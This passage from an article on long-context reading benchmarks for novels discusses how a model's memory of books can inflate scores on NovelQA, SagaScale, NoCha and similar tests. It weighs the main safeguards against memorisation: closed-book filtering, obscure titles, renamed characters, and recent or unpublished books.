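| SagaScale | Best model: 11.7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro with the text: 79.6% |

Memory may not be the only reason for the equal scores on *Too Long, Didn't Model*. A model can also make a reasonable guess for a typical novel, and its answer is scored against a flawed reference.

One can estimate how much of a score comes from the text. Let s be a model's score with the book and c its score without it. If the model keeps every answer it could give from memory, it answers a share

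(s − c) / (1 − c)

of the remaining questions by using the text. For GPT-4 on NovelQA, this is (0.469 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343), or 19%. A model that scored 46.9% therefore answered only about one in five of the questions that it could not answer from memory. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SagaScale, the same calculation gives at least 77%, since its own closed-book score was no higher than 11.7%.

The text may have contributed more than the estimated 19% for GPT-4, because the model had to answer all of a book's questions in one reply after a long prompt, which may have made it miss questions it could otherwise have answered.

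### Removing the questions a model can answer

SagaScale's closed-book scores are low because Du and colleagues dropped every question that GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the book. This step removed most of the candidate questions. After all the filters, 7.9% of the English questions and 13.4% of the Chinese ones remained. The lower English rate would fit with models knowing the English novels better, though the other filters may also have affected the two languages differently.

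Filtering leaves the four models that did it with little to gain from memory, but other models in the comparison, such as o1 and GPT-4o, may remember answers that those four did not. It also removes questions about the best-known plot turns, which models remember most easily. Another SagaScale filter works in the opposite direction by dropping questions whose keywords return few web search results. The remaining questions concern events that people discuss online but that four strong models could not recall, which may not be the events a typical reader would ask about.

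More fundamentally, the filter catches only complete answers from memory. A model might be unable to recall why Jean Valjean does something in a particular chapter, but still know who he is, who is pursuing him and how the book ends. That knowledge helps it find and interpret the right passage, so memory may still contribute to the score with the book even when the closed-book score is low.

Du and colleagues filtered the questions using models from 2025, so a later model may be able to answer some of the remaining ones from memory, particularly since SagaScale is public.

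### Obscure books and new names

WILDTRACE uses lesser-known works, but models still answered 38% of its candidate questions without the document. Some of these answers probably came from general knowledge or from clues in the question, but the figure shows that choosing unfamiliar titles is not enough to rule out memory of the book. The tale of Jack Tanerton and the burned letters, for example, seems to come from a Victorian writer whose work is now in the public domain. Few people read such a book today, but it can still be in the training data.

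Another guard against memorisation is to rename the characters, as InfiniteBench does, so that the names a model has memorised no longer appear in the text. But the plot, setting and style stay the same, and GPT-4 Turbo could recognise novels despite the swapped names. A captain hunting the white whale that took his leg is easy to identify under any name. Once a model has recognised the book, it can match the new names to the old ones and use what it remembers.

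### New books do not stay new

The most direct way to keep a model from relying on memory of a book is to test it on novels published after its training data ended. NoCha did this in 2024 with books that were nearly all at most about a year old. A model cannot judge claims about such a book from memory of its text, and because readers wrote the claims themselves, the answers were not online either.

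Using recently published books protects against memorization only until models with later training data are released. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the training data runs to June 2024 for GPT-4.1, October 2024 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, November 2024 for Grok 3 and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most or all of NoCha's books were published before those dates, so these models may have been trained on the text or reviews of some of them. The NoCha project page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, lists a November 2024 update that added 164 pairs of claims about 13 more books. Models whose training data runs into 2025 or later could have been trained on those books too. A rising score on NoCha may therefore reflect better reading, memory of the books, or both.

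A recent publication date also does less to rule out memory when a book belongs to a series. *The Eye of the Bedlam Bride*, the longest book in NoCha, continues a story with established characters. A model that knows the earlier volumes already has some of the information that the claims were meant to test.

Unpublished work avoids these problems. No model could have trained on the unpublished stories in *Reading Subtext*, but they were too short to test the effect of length. A novelist with an unpublished manuscript can test it by asking a model the same questions about the whole book and then about only the relevant chapters. One book gives only a rough measure, but memory of the text cannot explain any difference between the two sets of answers.
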